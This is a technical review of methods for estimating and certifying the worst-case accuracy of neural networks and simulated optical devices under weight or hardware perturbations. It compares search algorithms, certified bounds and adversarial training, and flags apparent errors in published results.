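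The evidence that the worst point is away from the corners is weaker for weights. The perturbation that LWC found for LeNet left many weights unmoved and moved others only partway. This doesn't prove the point, because some of those weights may have had no effect on accuracy. If so, moving them to a limit would not have changed the accuracy.

### A perturbation fitted to other examples

Worst-case accuracy depends on the dataset, so a perturbation found using one set of examples can be nearly the worst for that set but not for the set on which accuracy is reported.

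In the optical study this effect was small. For 3 of the 120 models, a device from another search had a higher error on the scoring examples than the device chosen on the 64 search examples. The effect also appeared in random sampling. Increasing the number of random devices from 1,000 to 16,256 could not lower the highest error on the search examples, but it changed the chosen device's error on the scoring examples by a factor of between 0.97 and 1.14, so the larger sample sometimes led to a less damaging choice.

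The random errors in the masks caused a larger loss. Every search had used the same fixed draw of these errors. Roy and colleagues then gave each searched device 20 new draws and compared its average error with that of the worst of 200 random devices, each with its own draw. The searched device still had the higher error in 116 of the 120 models. In the other four, all cavity models that had been trained against searched devices, its error was as low as 0.67 times that of the worst random device. A new search that used the average over eight draws also found a lower error than the worst random device's in those four models.

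A weight perturbation has millions of adjustable numbers instead of 32, so it can probably exploit more peculiarities of the examples it was fitted to. F-LWC searches on training data, and Yan and colleagues don't report how much of the possible drop in test accuracy it misses as a result.

### A search that maximises the wrong quantity

A search can miss the most damaging perturbation when it maximises a related quantity instead of the one that matters. For the heat-exchanger models, the main searches maximised the error averaged over the predicted pressure and two velocities at nearly 4,000 points, but an engineer might care only about the average pressure. In 6 of the 30 models, the device found by the search had a smaller error in average pressure than the worst of 1,000 random devices. For one model, 297 of the random devices were at least as bad as the searched one by this measure,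 although its overall error was 2.4 times the largest among the random devices.

Roy and colleagues then searched directly for the largest error in average pressure. For the same model, the device they found had 5.36 times the error of the first. They repeated this for a measure of the swirling speed and for nine more models with more detailed hardware. The direct search found a larger error in 77 of 78 cases, with less than half the evaluations. For 11 models, none of the 1,000 random devices had an average-pressure error above 1%, but the device from the direct search did.

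In the cavity task, only pressure differences matter because the cavity is closed, so adding the same amount to the pressure everywhere has no physical meaning. But this uniform offset made up 48% to 94% of the searched devices' squared pressure error. Roy and colleagues removed the offset from the score and repeated the gradient-sign search on six models. The searched device's lead over the random ones increased in all six.

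A weight search uses a surrogate loss in place of the number of correct answers, which is the quantity that matters. The example with two pictures shows how far cross-entropy can mislead the search. With two classes, the cross-entropy of one picture is ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

| Change a | First picture | Second picture | Accuracy | Total cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | right | wrong | 50% | 1.88 |
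| 0 | right | wrong | 50% | 1.51 |
| 0.3 | wrong | wrong | 0% | 1.49 |
| 1 | wrong | right | 50% | 1.61 |

The total cross-entropy is lowest at the midpoint of the range where both answers are wrong, because both are only slightly wrong there. A search that raises cross-entropy from a = 0 moves the weight down to −1, which makes the existing mistake worse but keeps the other answer correct. Smaller or additional steps wouldn't help.

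### Why weight PGD stops at chance accuracy

In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, weight PGD lowered accuracy exactly to chance on all five networks other than LeNet, for example to 10.00% on both CIFAR-10 networks. LWC lowered it below chance on all five, though only to 0.06% on VGG-16, where chance is 0.10%.

Such exact values suggest that the perturbed networks gave every picture the same answer. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 pictures in each of its ten classes, so a network that always gives the same answer gets exactly 1,000 of 10,000 right. A network guessing at random would typically get about 30 more or fewer than that, and would get exactly 1,000 right only about 1.3% of the time. Yan and colleagues don't publish the answers by class for weight PGD, so this is an inference, but the values are hard to explain otherwise.

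The search doesn't go further because it follows the slope of the cross-entropy. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 99.9% to class 1 for all of 1,000 pictures, 100 from each of ten classes. Consider a weight that raises the score of class 1 equally for every picture. The 900 pictures from other classes each contribute 0.999 to the slope, for a total of 899.1, while the 100 pictures from class 1 each contribute −0.001, for a total of −0.1. The search therefore keeps raising the score of class 1, which makes the 900 wrong answers more confident and leaves the 100 correct ones correct.

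The loss can rise a lot this way without changing the accuracy. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, which studies networks with bit flips in their stored weights, mentions a related practical problem.

That 2021 study found that damaging bit flips can raise the cross-entropy to ten or a hundred times its value on the intact weights, so its training method has to limit gradient size.

The cut-off margin leaves out the 900 wrong answers, so only the 100 remaining correct ones determine how the weights move. The search can then look for weight changes that make the network misclassify pictures of class 1.

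The LeNet with the most damaging perturbation that LWC found looks like the result of such a search. The table shows how it classified the handwritten digits, with percentages rounded to the nearest 10%. Almost all of its answers were among the four in the table.

| True digit | Answered 1 | Answered 2 | Answered 3 | Answered 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
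| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 9 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The network classifies most of the other digits as 1s, but it classifies 60% of the real 1s as 2s or 3s. Answering 1 every time would have given it an accuracy of 11.35%, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are 1s. Misclassifying most of the 1s brings its accuracy below that level. The rounded table implies an accuracy of about 4.5%, compared with the reported average of 7.35% over three trained copies.

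Yan and colleagues also report that the perturbed LeNet was more confident when it was wrong, with an average confidence of 0.90 for wrong answers and 0.47 for correct ones. Many of the remaining correct answers therefore probably had small margins, and a longer search might have overturned some of them.

F-LWC's result on LeNet, 11.31%, is four pictures below the 11.35% a network would score by always predicting 1. It may have stopped on the same plateau, though the match could be a coincidence. On the other three networks F-LWC went far below chance, so it doesn't always get stuck there. Weight PGD's 13.44% on LeNet is higher than the share of any single digit, so the perturbed network must still have classified some pictures of at least two digits correctly.

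### Checks for a missed perturbation

A sensible set of restarts includes one from zero, one from a slightly jittered zero and several from random points in the box. A weight that starts near one limit may have to move almost 2ε to reach the other, so runs from random points need at least 2ε/η steps. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* reports the worst result over 80 restarts. Random restarts alone may add little, as Doldo and colleagues found for images. In the optical study, 30 of the 100 worst devices for models trained on varied hardware came from gradient-sign runs that started from another method's result, and 6 came from gradient-sign runs that started from random points. The equivalent for weights is to start a margin search from the perturbation that weight PGD returns.

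Running the search with both the cut-off margin and cross-entropy takes twice the compute, but can reveal a plateau. Counting the network's predictions by class also helps. If nearly all of them fall in one class and the accuracy equals that class's share of the dataset, the search has probably stalled. A further run can then use only the images the network still classifies correctly, adding back any others that become correct again. The program should compare the results of all runs by accuracy on the scoring images, whichever loss guided them.

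Coordinate ascent, which uses no gradients, found damaging perturbations that the independent gradient runs missed in the optical models trained at the centre of the box. But with a million weights, a single round would take a million forward passes. A faster version could start from the perturbation that the gradient search found and reverse or remove it for a whole layer or channel at a time, keeping any change that lowers accuracy. A thousand such trials take as much computation as about eleven 30-step gradient searches, or less if the program tries them on a sample of the images first. Yan and colleagues compared their searches only with weight PGD and random draws, so how much damage this version would find on real weights is still unknown.

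## Can guaranteed bounds show how far off the estimate is?

The accuracy found by a search is an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy. A certified bound gives a lower limit by proving that no permitted perturbation can push accuracy below some level. If a search finds 22% and the certified bound is 15%, the search is off by at most 7 percentage points. In practice, certified bounds are tight only for very small perturbations, single layers or tiny networks. With a perturbation limit like 0.03 on every weight of a deep network, they are too low to show whether a search came close to the worst case.

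### What a gap means

A wide gap between the estimate and the guaranteed bound means that the search missed a more damaging perturbation, the bound is loose, or both, and the size of the gap doesn't indicate which. If the gap is narrow, both values are close to the true worst-case accuracy.

Accuracy can't fall below zero, so zero is always a guaranteed lower bound. F-LWC found 0.00% for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, the lowest possible accuracy. Its estimate of 1.51% for ConvNet is at most 1.51 points too high. Computing a tighter bound becomes useful when the estimate is well above zero, either because ε is small or because the network withstands perturbation.

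Most certificates prove, for one picture at a time, that no permitted perturbation changes the network's answer. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pictures that are answered correctly and have such a proof. It can be lower than the true worst-case accuracy even if every proof is as tight as possible. Suppose one weight can change by any amount a between −1 and 1, and two pictures have margins 0.5 − a and 0.5 + a. Each picture can be misclassified, so neither has a certificate and the guaranteed accuracy is 0%. But no single value of a misclassifies both, so the worst-case accuracy is 50%. A search that reports 50% is therefore exactly right, even though its estimate is 50 points above the guaranteed accuracy.

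### Intervals through two layers

The simplest certificates use interval propagation, which computes the lowest and highest value each unit can take and passes these ranges to the next layer.

An example network has two inputs, both equal to 1, two hidden units, and two output scores, A for the correct class and B for the other. Hidden unit 1 has weights 0.7 and 0.3, and hidden unit 2 has weights 0.2 and 0.3. Score A has weights 1.0 and 0.2 on the hidden units, and score B has a weight of 0.4 on each. Every weight can change by up to 0.1.

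| Quantity | Unperturbed | Lowest | Highest | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden unit 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Score A | 1.1 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 0.78 |
| Score B | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Margin, A − B | 0.5 | −0.20 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

The lowest A, for example, is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The lowest margin is the lowest A minus the highest B, or −0.20. Since this is negative, the intervals can't rule out a wrong answer.

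In fact, no permitted perturbation changes the answer. The bound of −0.20 combines the lowest A, which occurs when hidden unit 1 is 0.8, with the highest B, which occurs when it is 1.2, and the unit can't have both values at once. Subtracting the two sets of weights first avoids this contradiction. The margin then weights the hidden units by 0.6 and −0.2, and the perturbation can lower each weight by 0.2, so the smallest margin is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.04. A single sign step of 0.1 finds exactly this perturbation, so the whole gap between 0.04 and −0.20 comes from the looseness of the proof's bound.

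Subtracting first fixes only the last layer. In a deeper network, the same contradictions arise wherever units share inputs. The widths also grow faster than the values. A unit with 100 inputs of size 1 and random weights of ±0.1 typically has a sum of about 1 (√100 × 0.1), because positive and negative terms largely cancel. The widths add up regardless of sign, so the unit's range is ten times as wide as each input's. Five such layers widen the range 100,000-fold, before counting the perturbations that each layer adds.

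### Certified regions of weight space

Linear bounds are tighter than interval bounds because they track how each value depends on the weights. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses them to find a radius ε within which the network's answer for one image provably can't change. Its main result is stated for fully connected ReLU networks and allows only one layer's weights to change.

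If y can range from l to u and this range includes zero, the unit's output lies between two parallel lines:

s × y and s × (y − l), where s = u / (u − l).

For a range from −1 to 3, the lines are 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1). Replacing every such unit by its lines gives upper and lower limits on each score that are linear in the perturbed weights. The perturbation can then raise the upper limit by at most

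ε × (sum of the absolute slopes) × (sum of the perturbed layer's absolute inputs),

where the slopes describe how the limit on the score depends on each unit in the perturbed layer. The answer is certain if the correct class's lower limit exceeds every other class's upper limit. The program repeatedly halves the range of candidate radii to find the largest ε it can certify.

When two layers change, Weng and colleagues switch to intervals from the second perturbed layer onwards. Each of that layer's sums has a midpoint, its value with unperturbed weights and every input in the middle of its range. Their upper limit lies above this midpoint by

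Σ |wᵢ|rᵢ + ε Σ uᵢ,

where rᵢ is half the width of input i's range and uᵢ its highest value. The lower limit should lie equally far below the midpoint, but the printed formula adds one of its terms in ε instead of subtracting it. In the small example, that would put the lowest A at 0.97, although A can fall to 0.75. With the sign corrected, the lowest margin is −0.28, which is worse than the −0.20 from the table. The corrected formula multiplies ε by the highest value of each hidden unit even when it computes the lowest score.

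They also compared certified radii with the weight changes made by an attack on networks of ten fully connected layers. The attack makes a network misclassify chosen pictures while trying to keep its other answers the same. The table gives the largest change the attack made to any weight in the layer.

| Perturbed layer | MNIST, certified | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attack |
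|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.150 |

In the last layer, the attack is about six to nine times larger than the certified radius. Three layers earlier, it is 9,000 to 21,000 times larger. Weng and colleagues suggest that earlier layers are more vulnerable, but they also say that their bound loosens with each layer it passes through. The loosening probably has a much stronger effect, because on MNIST the certified radius shrinks about 4,000-fold between layers 10 and 7, while the attack shrinks by less than half.

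The attack also makes the gap look larger than it is, because it wasn't designed to find the smallest harmful change. Running a sign search at a series of values of ε would give a fairer comparison.

### Bounding the margin layer by layer

Tsai and colleagues give a simpler formula. They assume that each unit's output is never negative, never falls as its weighted sum rises, and never changes by more than the sum does. If only layer N of an L-layer network changes, the margin between two classes changes by at most

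ε × S × R₍N+1₎ × … × R₍L−1₎ × D.

S is the sum of the absolute inputs to layer N. Each R is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit of a later layer. D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' final weights. The formula multiplies the error by the largest possible amplification at each later layer, so the bound grows exponentially with depth, as interval bounds do.

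The earlier last-layer limit, 2ε times the sum of the layer's inputs, gives a test of a search program that takes little computation. If the search perturbs only the last layer and its objective is the unclipped margin for one image and one rival class, it should reach the limit exactly.

When every layer is perturbed, Tsai and colleagues add one such term per layer, using enlarged hidden outputs. In the small example, the terms are 0.16 for the first layer and 0.38 for the second, so the margin can't fall below 0.5 − 0.54 = −0.04. This bound is tighter than both interval results but still below the true minimum of 0.04.

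With three or more layers, the theorem as printed can fail if some weights are negative. The theorem computes the enlarged outputs by raising every weight after the first layer by ε, but raising an input that has a negative weight lowers the result. Suppose the input is 1, two first-layer units each have a weight of 1, and one second-layer unit combines them with weights −1 and 2. Two scores each equal that unit's output times the same final weight, so the margin between them is zero.

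With ε = 0.1, the theorem bounds the second-layer output by 1.1 × (−0.9) + 1.1 × 2.1 = 1.32 and the change in the margin by 0.264. Both bounds are too low, because lowering the first unit to 0.9 instead gives an output of 0.9 × (−0.9) + 1.1 × 2.1 = 1.50, and the margin can change by 0.30. Using the upper ends of properly computed intervals would fix this. The multi-layer formula also sums absolute weights by column, but it should sum them by row, as the single-layer formula does.

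### The exact smallest change in one layer

An exact answer exists for a narrower problem. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, let one layer change and choose the exact scores that the perturbed network must produce. They then derive the smallest change that produces them, measured by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The derivation requires the later layers to be locally invertible, so that the desired scores determine what the perturbed layer must output. For one picture, the answer is

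ΔW = d zᵀ / |z|², with length |d| / |z|,

where z lists the layer's inputs, d is the required change in its outputs, and the bars denote length. For several pictures, a matrix called the pseudoinverse takes the place of zᵀ/|z|².

In the last layer of the small example, z is (1.0, 0.5). The smallest weight change that closes the margin of 0.5 lowers A by 0.25 and raises B by 0.25. The formula does this by changing the weights on hidden unit 1 by 0.2 and those on hidden unit 2 by 0.1, for a length of 0.316. Changing all four weights by 0.167 also closes the margin. That perturbation is longer, at 0.333, but its largest single change is 0.167 instead of 0.2. The formula therefore doesn't give the smallest ε that can change an answer.

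The minimum also depends on the chosen scores. In earlier layers, other scores that also change the label might need a smaller perturbation.

Evans and Tanner compared the exact minimum with a gradient search on the same weights. They used one input point and a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. The search trained each layer's weights in turn for 3,000 epochs towards a wrong class, with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the change. The table gives the length of the change that the search found, with the resulting margin in brackets. A negative margin means the label changed.

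| Layer | Exact minimum | Search, λ = 1 | Search, λ = 100 | Search, λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 (−1.75) | 0.043 (5.29) | 0.022 (5.48) |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 (−15.17) | 0.126 (1.53) | 0.074 (3.18) |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 (−4.25) | 0.130 (0.80) | 0.087 (2.42) |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195 (−4.93) | 0.110 (−0.32) | 0.090 (0.76) |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406 (−14.17) | 0.112 (−0.40) | 0.091 (0.73) |

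No search changed the label with a perturbation shorter than the exact minimum. With λ = 100, the search came within 7% of the minimum in layers 4 and 5 but failed to change the label in the other three. With λ = 1, it always changed the label, but its perturbations were 1.3 to 3.9 times the minimum length. The large negative margins suggest that it overshot mostly because the penalty was weak, not because the direction was bad. LWC has the same difficulty with its constant c.

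This is encouraging for gradient searches in general, but it is weak evidence about F-LWC, because the search here used ordinary gradients, one layer, one input and no limit on individual weights.

### A length bound for several layers

When several layers can change, Evans and Tanner have no closed formula for the smallest perturbation. They prove that it is never longer than the smallest perturbation confined to one of those layers, so a single-layer minimum can't certify the whole network. They also prove that any perturbation that changes the label must satisfy

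margin ≤ √2 × Λ × |ΔW|,

where Λ, the Lipschitz constant, limits how far the scores can move per unit length of weight change. The guarantee holds only if Λ is valid for every perturbation it is meant to cover. In a ten-layer linear network, they could calculate a valid Λ for each layer separately. The changes found by retraining never fell below the resulting limit and followed a similar trend from layer to layer.

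For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Λ was only an estimate, based on the slopes at the trained weights. The network had been trained so that pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, would trigger a hidden misclassification. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and the estimate of Λ was about 564, so weight changes shorter than 0.0032 should be safe. Pruning 16% of the weights, a change of length 0.073, left the label intact, but pruning 17%, a change of length 0.091, altered it. The label therefore changed somewhere between 23 and 29 times the supposedly safe length, though a search for the most damaging direction would probably find a shorter change that alters it.

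A bound on the length of the total weight change becomes much weaker when each weight has its own limit. If each of k weights can change by up to ε, the total change can have a length of up to ε√k. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so √k is about 3,300, and a safe length of 0.0032 covers all such changes only for ε up to about 0.000001. Yan and colleagues used an ε of 0.03, about 30,000 times larger.

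Evans and Tanner also applied a linear approximation of their exact formula to Phi-2, a language model. The approximation suggested that compression could reduce the rank of the weight matrices (the number of independent directions they retain) from 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing the outputs tested. The Lipschitz estimate gave a minimum rank of about 2,100. Evans and Tanner describe the approximation as a sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

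### A certificate on small and full-sized boxes

Roy and colleagues compared a certified bound with a search on the same models, shrinking the box to see where the two diverge. They used two of their optical models for the porous-material task, with ten test inputs each. Their Taylor-model bound replaces each layer's mask with a second-order polynomial in the device settings, adds a proved limit on the remainder, and carries both through the network. The table gives the errors for one model and the ratio of the bound to the search result for both models.

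| Box size (1 = full) | Highest error found | Proved upper limit | Limit ÷ found, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.400% | 2.416% | 1.01 |
| 0.005 | 2.410% | 2.578% | 1.07–1.09 |
| 0.01 | 2.424% | 4.915% | 2.03–2.46 |
| 0.03 | 2.478% | 315.7% | 127–160 |
| 0.1 | 2.679% | 13,100% | 4,880–6,120 |
| 1 | 6.719% | 4 billion % | 600–850 million |

For deviations up to a size of 0.005, the proof shows that the search came within 9% of the true worst error. But the model has an error of about 2.40% even without any deviation. At 0.005, the search raised that error by about 0.01 percentage points, while the bound allows a rise of about 0.18 percentage points. The bound is therefore too loose to confirm the search's estimate of the damage that deviations cause, since it allows a rise more than ten times as large as the one the search found.

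At full size the bound is useless. The experiment can't show how much of the bound's growth comes from real nonlinearity and how much from looseness in the proof. But the highest error found rose less than threefold over the whole range, so looseness probably accounts for most of the growth, unless the search missed a far larger error.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. When Roy and colleagues allowed for rounding errors of 0.00001 in each mask entry, the bound was already 1.72 to 2.02 times the highest error found at a size of 0.001. An earlier version of the simulator had a jump in how it rounded mask values, which alone made the bound useless at every size. Networks on analog memory also round the signals between layers, so a similar proof for them would have to handle such jumps.

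A standard remedy is to split the box, certify each piece and keep the worst limit. Bringing each piece down to a size of 0.005 would mean cutting each of the 32 settings into 200 parts, which would produce about 4 × 10⁷³ pieces. A network with a million perturbed weights would have a million directions to split instead of 32. Splitting only a few settings wouldn't have helped in the pilot study, because it took 22 of the 40 variables to account for 80% of the second-order effects.

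## Does training against a fast search protect against a stronger one?

Training against a fast search can protect against a stronger one, but there is little evidence of this for weight perturbations. In simulated optical hardware with 32 settings, Roy and colleagues found that training on devices found by a search also helped against searches the training hadn't used. For weights, the main test is A-TRICE, the training method that Yan and colleagues built on F-LWC. Its published results contain contradictions, so the size of its benefit is uncertain.

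### Why training needs a fast search

Measuring a finished network takes one search, so even a slow method is practical. Adversarial weight training needs a new search before every update, because each update changes the weights and therefore the most damaging perturbation. With mini-batches of 128 pictures, one pass through CIFAR-10 takes 391 updates. If each update needed a full F-LWC run on ResNet-18, at 9.5 minutes per run, the pass would take 2.6 days.

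Searching only on the current mini-batch greatly reduces the computation. Ten sign steps and the update itself then take about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. LWC, with 20 iterations for each of eight trial values of its constant c, would take about 160 times as much.

Tuning multiplies the computing time again. If a designer tries 25 combinations of settings and trains three copies of each, scoring the 75 networks takes about 12 hours with F-LWC and about 200 hours with LWC using eight values of c.

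### How training can defeat only the cheap search

Training lowers the loss at the perturbation the search returns. It can do this by making the network withstand damage to its weights, or by changing the loss surface so that the search goes in a harmless direction.

The two-weight example from earlier can show both. If the interaction has strength c, the loss rises by 0.12a + 0.08b − c·ab. A single full sign step from zero always ends at (1, 1), where the loss rises by 0.20 − c. At (1, −1) it rises by 0.04 + c.

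| Interaction c | Rise found by one step | Largest rise in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.54 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 1.04 |

If training can adjust c, it lowers the one-step rise by making c larger. Until c reaches 0.08, this also lowers the true worst case. Beyond that, each update still lowers the one-step rise but makes the true worst case worse. Adding random noise to the training doesn't correct this, because the average rise under independent, zero-mean shifts is zero for every c. A search with small steps would reveal the problem, as it did earlier for c = 1.

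### A-TRICE step by step

A-TRICE combines one sign step with random noise. For each mini-batch, Yan and colleagues do the following:

1. Run the pictures through the network with its current weights W and compute the surrogate loss.
2. Move every weight by a fixed distance s against the sign of its slope, which gives a damaged copy of the network.
3. Run the same pictures through the damaged copy and compute the ordinary training loss, loss_p.
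4. Draw a random perturbation, add it to W, and compute the training loss again, loss_n.
5. Update W using the gradient of (1 − α) × loss_n + α × loss_p, where α sets the balance between the two.

This takes three forward and three backward passes per mini-batch, or about three times the computation of ordinary training. The search in step 2 is the coarsest possible version of F-LWC, because it computes the gradient once, on one mini-batch, and always starts from zero perturbation.

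The noise in step 4 comes from TRICE, the same group's earlier method, which aims to raise a low percentile of accuracy. The program draws each shift from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ and replaces any value above a chosen cutoff with the cutoff itself, so the shifts follow a right-censored Gaussian distribution. With a cutoff of σ, this changes 16% of the draws and makes the average shift −0.083σ. The lower side has no cutoff, so some shifts can exceed the perturbation bound.

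Step 2 of the printed algorithm refers to the surrogate with the sign error described earlier, so a literal implementation would train on perturbations that correct mistakes. The algorithm also keeps the weights from whichever pass gives the highest validation accuracy without perturbation, which can select weights that are past their most robust point. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, a ResNet-18's accuracy under weight noise peaked early in ordinary training and then declined while its accuracy without noise was still rising.

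### What A-TRICE gained

Yan and colleagues compare A-TRICE with variation-aware training, which adds ordinary Gaussian noise to the weights during training. They report that, across a range of perturbation bounds, A-TRICE raised worst-case accuracy by up to 30 percentage points more on LeNet, 33 on ConvNet and 31 on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. They concede that accuracy can still be very low at a bound of 0.03.

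Their ablation on ConvNet separates the contribution of the noise from that of the sign step at five levels of device variation.

| Training method | Level 0 | Level 0.10 | Level 0.20 | Level 0.30 | Level 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.93% | 12.20% | 3.34% | 1.51% | 0.68% |
| TRICE (noise only) | 84.52% | 34.16% | 8.86% | 4.30% | 2.85% |
| A-TRICE (noise and sign step) | 84.17% | 56.05% | 16.05% | 10.13% | 10.74% |

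At a level of 0.10, the noise adds 22 points and the sign step adds another 22, while unperturbed accuracy falls by less than two points. At higher levels, both gains are much smaller.

The levels appear to be ten times the perturbation bound, so 0.30 corresponds to 0.03. The main evidence is that the 1.51% for ordinary training exactly matches the F-LWC result for ConvNet at 0.03, where LWC gave 4.27%. This match also suggests that the ablation used F-LWC for scoring, although Yan and colleagues say their final worst-case figures come from LWC. If it did, the ablation tested A-TRICE against a longer version of the search used in its training.

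The last two A-TRICE results are also close to the chance level of 10%, so the search may have stalled there, as weight PGD did on other networks. Accuracy rises slightly between them, from 10.13% to 10.74%, but the worst-case accuracy of a fixed network can't rise with the bound, because a larger bound permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. Either Yan and colleagues trained a separate network for each level, or the search missed a more damaging perturbation at the highest one.

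They did not compare A-TRICE with purely adversarial training, reasoning that it is just the special case α = 1. But that case could still perform better than the setting they chose, and their own results suggest it might. In 2022, Yan and colleagues trained networks against perturbations found by LWC and reported a worst-case accuracy of 67.09% for ConvNet at a bound of 0.03. That is 57 percentage points above the A-TRICE result at what seems to be the same bound.

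LWC was used to generate the training perturbations and, as far as the paper indicates, to measure the final 67.09%, so the networks may have learned to resist LWC in particular. The same concern applies to the 2022 finding that adversarial training lets ConvNet and ResNet-18 tolerate perturbation bounds about 1.7 times larger while losing at most five points of accuracy. ConvNet's limit rose from 0.003 to 0.005, and ResNet-18's from 0.005 to 0.008.

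### Choosing with one search and scoring with another

Yan and colleagues chose the protection methods' settings with F-LWC but scored the final networks with LWC, which guards against a selection effect. The accuracy found by a search is the true worst-case accuracy plus any further drop the search missed, so picking the setting with the highest found accuracy favours networks on which the search misses a lot.

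Suppose setting A has a worst-case accuracy of 20% and F-LWC finds 25%, while setting B has a worst-case accuracy of 10% and F-LWC finds 40%. Tuning with F-LWC would select B, and if F-LWC also supplied the final score, the published figure would be 40%. A second search that found 12% for B would show that 40% was too high, but B would still be the selected setting. To select A instead, the designer would have to rescore the best few candidates with the second search before choosing.

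LWC isn't a fully independent check on networks trained against F-LWC, because both searches follow gradients of the same kind of surrogate loss. A network on which those gradients are misleading could pass both. LWC also isn't always the stronger search, as the ConvNet result without protective training showed. A search from random starting points, or one without gradients, would be a more independent check, but no one appears to have run one on the A-TRICE networks.

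### A baseline that changed between papers

The 2022 and 2023 papers both report the variation-aware baseline's worst-case accuracy at a bound of 0.03, but three of the four averages differ between the papers.

| Network and dataset | Variation-aware, 2022 | Variation-aware, 2023 | Adversarial, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 18.58 ± 0.80% | 81.58 ± 0.80% | 98.26 ± 1.05% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 63.71 ± 3.76% | 3.71 ± 3.76% | 67.09 ± 3.85% |
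| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 32.84 ± 17.20% | 2.84 ± 1.20% | 34.84 ± 13.20% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3.57 ± 3.48% | 3.57 ± 3.48% | 7.41 ± 8.10% |

These look like copying errors, not new measurements. The LeNet figures contain the same digits in a different order, the ConvNet and ResNet-18 figures differ only by a missing first digit, and most of the standard deviations are identical.

The papers' text doesn't show which version is right. Both papers describe adversarial training as slightly better than variation-aware training, which fits the 2022 figures for ConvNet and ResNet-18. But the 2023 paper also says variation-aware training improves ConvNet by at most 10 points, which fits 3.71% and rules out 63.71%.

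If variation-aware training really keeps ConvNet at 63.71%, A-TRICE's 10.13% is far below the baseline it is supposed to beat. Until someone repeats the experiment, any comparison with this baseline is unreliable, including the 33-point gain.

### Training on random and searched devices

Roy and colleagues ran a cleaner test on their optical models. They trained models that had already been trained on random devices for 30 more passes, in three ways. The first continued with random devices. The second used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short way along the gradient before computing each update. The third, mixed fine-tuning, used a random device for about half of the mini-batches and a device found by search for the rest. The search started at a random point in the box and took two sign steps, each half the distance from the centre to a limit.

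They then attacked every model with all their searches, three of which (random corners, coordinate ascent and CMA-ES) were not used in training. For each task, the table gives the highest error, averaged over five models. The last column compares mixed fine-tuning with fine-tuning on random devices only, using just those three searches.

| Task | Random devices only | SAM | Mixed | Reduction, all searches | Reduction, unused searches |
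|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porous material | 5.57% | 5.09% | 4.35% | 22% | 17% |
| Swirling flow | 25.1% | 25.1% | 21.9% | 13% | 13% |
| Cavity | 2.37% | 3.96% | 1.34% | 44% | 43% |
| Heat exchanger | 1.13% | 1.38% | 0.952% | 16% | 13% |

In all 20 combinations of task and random seed, mixed fine-tuning gave the lowest searched error of the six training methods, and also the lowest error under searches not used in training. The reductions were nearly as large under searches that don't use gradients. Most of the benefit should have disappeared under those searches if training had merely made the sign search worse at finding harmful perturbations.

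Extra computation probably doesn't explain the result. The two search steps triple the work for half of the mini-batches, so mixed fine-tuning takes about twice as much computation as continuing with random devices. SAM also takes twice as much, and it made results worse on two of the four tasks. The protection didn't reduce accuracy either. On average, the mixed models had the lowest error at the centre of the box among the models trained on varied hardware.

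The random starting points may be important. A-TRICE starts every search from zero, so a network can adapt to one predictable step, whereas Roy and colleagues trained their models against searches that started from a new random point each time. They didn't test this factor separately, and a search over 32 settings has far fewer ways to do damage than a search over millions of weights.

Even after mixed fine-tuning, the device found by the search had 1.08 to 2.44 times the error of the worst of 200 random devices, so random testing still underestimates the worst case in models trained to resist it.

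### When adversarial weight training fails outright

Tsai and colleagues got a very different result when they adversarially trained a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits against weight perturbations of up to 0.01 and then attacked it with 200 steps of weight PGD.

| Bound in the attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial weight training | Training with a margin penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.32% | 10% | 80.3% |
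| 0.005 | 19.01% | 12% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 9.74% | 10% | 39.83% |
| 0.02 | 8.92% | 12% | 39.57% |

This network most likely never learned to recognise digits at all, rather than learning to resist its training search and then falling to a stronger one. With a bound of 0.001, a tenth of the training bound, its accuracy is already at chance level, while ordinary training keeps 70%. Its accuracy also doesn't fall as the bound grows. Tsai and colleagues don't report its accuracy without an attack, so this isn't certain. They attribute the difficulty to the search and the training changing the same weights in opposite directions.

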